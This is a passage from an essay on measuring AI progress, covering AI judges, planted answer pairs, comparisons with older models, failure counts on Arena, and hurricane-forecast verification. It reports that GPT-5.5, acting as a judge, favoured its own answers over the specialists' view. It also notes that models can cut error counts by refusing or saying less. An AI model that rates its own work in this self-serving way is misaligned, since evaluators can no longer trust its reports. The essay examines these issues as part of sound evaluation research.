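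Researchers often use AI judges because they are cheaper than human experts. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had leading models and human specialists judge the same blind comparisons of medical answers. The AI judges generally agreed with the specialists on which model was best, but they ranked the rest significantly differently and reported larger gaps between models. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ratings correlated negatively, on average, with the specialists'. A company that used its new model as the judge could therefore mistake the model's preference for its own answers for a real gain.

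### Planting pairs with a known answer

When judges split evenly between two models' answers, the answers may be equally good, or the judges may be unable to tell which are better. Researchers can find out by including some pairs where they already know the better answer. For example, they could take a correct answer about a medicine and make a copy with the wrong dose. If judges usually catch such errors but still split evenly between the two models, the models probably don't differ much in errors of that kind.

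Engineers use a similar check for audio codecs, which compress sound. *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (BS.1116, 2015), a standard from the International Telecommunication Union, describes how to test codecs whose faults are very hard to hear. A listener can switch freely between three versions of a recording. Version A is the original, and B and C are the compressed version and the original again, in random order. The listener grades B and C on a scale where 5 means no audible fault, and may give only one of them a 5. Cautious listeners who would otherwise have called both perfect must therefore guess.

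In each trial, the tester subtracts the hidden original's grade from the compressed version's. The differences average about zero for a listener who is guessing and below zero for one who can hear the faults. A statistical test identifies listeners who did no better than guessing, and the tester can leave out their grades. AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation* describes a related listening test that excludes listeners who grade the hidden original below 90 out of 100.

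The ITU says testers must never drop listeners merely because their grades differ from the average. A similar rule would have helped in the dispute over GPT-4.5, whose admirers questioned voters' taste because those voters had preferred the older model. Planted pairs would have given the admirers a better reason to trust or discount a voter, at least for qualities where one answer is clearly better.

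With AI, planted pairs can also limit how large an unseen gain could be. Suppose judges pick the better planted answer with probability q. If a fraction f of real requests contains an equally noticeable improvement, and judges have no overall preference on the rest, the new model should win a share of

1/2 + f(q − 1/2)

Suppose the new model wins 102 of 200 votes, so the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 44% to 58%. If the judges were right on 90% of the planted pairs, at most about 20% of requests contain an improvement as noticeable as the planted ones. If they were right on only 55%, the same vote would be consistent with an improvement on every request.

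Screening each judge takes many planted pairs. With 20 pairs, a judge must get 15 right to rule out guessing at the usual 5% significance level. A judge who is right 70% of the time would fail this test more than half the time. With 50 pairs, about 86% of such judges would pass, but every judge would have less time for the real comparisons.

Planted errors that nobody can detect make judges look less skilled than they are. Obvious ones make them look more skilled, so the ITU recommends leaving very easy items out of the screening. It also warns that as codecs improve, fewer listeners will be able to hear the remaining faults, and someone who qualified for an earlier test may not qualify for the next. Likewise, a panel that could catch the mistakes of 2024 models may miss those of 2026 models.

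Even a well-screened panel doesn't show what most users would notice. The ITU says the results strictly apply only to the listeners who took part and are not mainly meant to describe the general public. Planting flaws to test raters also has limits. Researchers can put a wrong name in a wedding speech, but they can't put in a joke that everyone agrees is worse.

### Going back to an old model

Comparing a new model with one from two years earlier often makes it easier to test for progress. Suppose a company releases eight models in that time, each 20 Arena points ahead of the last. Each new model would win only 53% of votes against its predecessor, but the eighth would win about 72% against the model that came before all eight. Detecting that preference takes about 57 votes, compared with 3,200 for a single step. The comparison also doesn't depend on people's memories, which may make an old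 model seem better or worse than it was.

METR's time horizons show how much the starting point matters. In Obsolete, Lovely gives GPT-3.5 a time horizon of 36 seconds. By that estimate, the step to GPT-4 that astonished early ChatGPT users was only about eightfold, much smaller than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

A new model could beat a two-year-old one easily even if all the improvement came in the first year. A test for a recent stall therefore needs a third model from about a year ago. If judges who have passed a screening prefer the newest model to that one on hard requests, progress has not stopped.

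It is harder to tell whether progress has slowed than whether it has stopped. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that no scale for AI capability has equal steps, so a smaller rise in points need not mean a smaller improvement, as with the HumanEval scores. It is still possible to test for a complete stall, because two equally capable models should tie on any fair scale.

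The test must also let each model work as people would use it. The website described in VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o*, for example, left out GPT-5's reasoning. Conversely, a test can overstate the model's improvement if only the new model can search the web. The result may accurately reflect how much better the product is, but the model itself would explain only part of the difference.

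### Counting failures

A preference vote doesn't show whether either answer is good enough, so Peter Gostev of Arena counted how often voters rejected both. He presents the results in *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), a talk published by AI Engineer. In contests between the top 25 models, voters rejected both answers 17% to 20% of the time before reasoning models, about 12% after o1 and about 9% in the latest period. On expert software requests, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

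Chen and colleagues found no such fall, but their data ended in August 2024, just before o1 was released. Arena's voters therefore seem to have become noticeably more satisfied during the period when many people were reporting a plateau. The fall was smaller in medicine, finance and law, which is consistent with uneven progress, though people may have started asking harder questions in those fields.

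Gostev warns that the mix of requests has changed over time. The decline understates the improvement if people now ask for more ambitious software, and overstates it if they ask for simpler things. Sending one set of old requests to models from different years would avoid this problem. The count also misses cases where only one answer was bad. If two models failed independently and equally often, a 9% chance of both failing would mean that each failed 30% of the time.

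Counting one kind of error can also reveal a lack of progress. Gostev wrote roughly 155 nonsensical questions, such as how much of the variation in a team's release schedule comes from its code's indentation and how much from the length of its variable names. An AI judge graded whether each model challenged the question. Recent Claude models usually did, but OpenAI's and Google's models went along with the nonsense about half the time, and their newer versions were not clearly better. More reasoning sometimes made the results worse. A user who cared mainly about whether a model challenges nonsense would have been right to report a plateau in OpenAI's and Google's models.

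Error counts include only the errors someone recognises, so they are still limited by the judge's ability. A model can also make fewer mistakes by refusing requests or saying less. If a count treats a typo and a wrong drug dose alike, it can fall while the answers become more dangerous.

### Scoring by what happens: hurricane forecasts

Outcomes are more reliable than judges when they are known soon and leave little room for argument. For example, forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model can be checked against what the storms did. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good on average as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model is a specialised forecasting system, so its progress is little evidence of progress in chatbots.

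Tests on past storms can overstate a model's skill if its developers used those storms, even indirectly, when choosing how to build it. Live forecasts avoid this problem because nobody knows the outcome yet. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that in the 2026 season through 6 September, an AI model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and roughly matched them on storm strength.

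A coastal resident would have had little chance of noticing this improvement. The official five-day forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025 were off by an average of 162 nautical miles. Cutting the error by 30% would reduce it by about 49 nautical miles, but errors vary so much between storms that someone who sees one hurricane every few years could not detect the change. The center also uses DeepMind's model in preparing its own forecasts, so the public benefits without knowing the source.

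The center has a way to check that better results don't just reflect easier storms. As Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, explain, it measures the distance between each predicted position and the storm's actual position. It then makes the same calculation for a simple baseline model, which uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but nothing about the current state of the atmosphere. The forecast's skill is

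100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In 2025, the official two-day forecasts of Atlantic storms had a skill of 72%, meaning their average error was 28% of the baseline's. If the storms had been unusually easy to predict, the baseline's error would have fallen too. An AI company could make a similar comparison by giving the same new tasks to an old model and its latest one.

The result still depends on which outcome the testers choose. Three days before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the right place. The main traditional models were too far west and at least a day late (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). But DeepMind's model predicted the storm's strength less well than the official forecast did (Meszaros, 2026, *How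 AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The contrast was even sharper for the European weather centre's AI model in 2025, which was very good at predicting storms' paths but worse than the simple baseline at predicting their strength.

A forecast's average error doesn't measure everything people need from it. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a city want predictions that don't swing back and forth every six hours. Human forecasters therefore change their predictions gradually and accept some loss of accuracy. DeepMind's model had the lowest errors on Hurricane Lowell's path, but its early forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones.

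Small samples are another problem. The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but they covered a small number of storms, and consecutive forecasts of the same storm tend to have the same errors. The record of a storm's path also involves some judgment, because analysts smooth out its short-term movements. These adjustments are typically a few miles, so they matter little for a five-day forecast but could affect a close comparison of 12-hour forecasts.

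The biggest limitation is that many tasks have no result that can be checked soon. A forecast of a storm's landfall can be checked within five days, and software can check a mathematical proof as soon as someone writes it in a form the software can read, but a research plan may take years to succeed or fail. Because companies also find it easiest to train models on work with quick, clear results, outcome scores could keep rising while models got no better at planning research. People still have to grade that kind of work by hand, as Epoch AI's staff did, and planted pairs are still needed to show whether the graders would notice an improvement.
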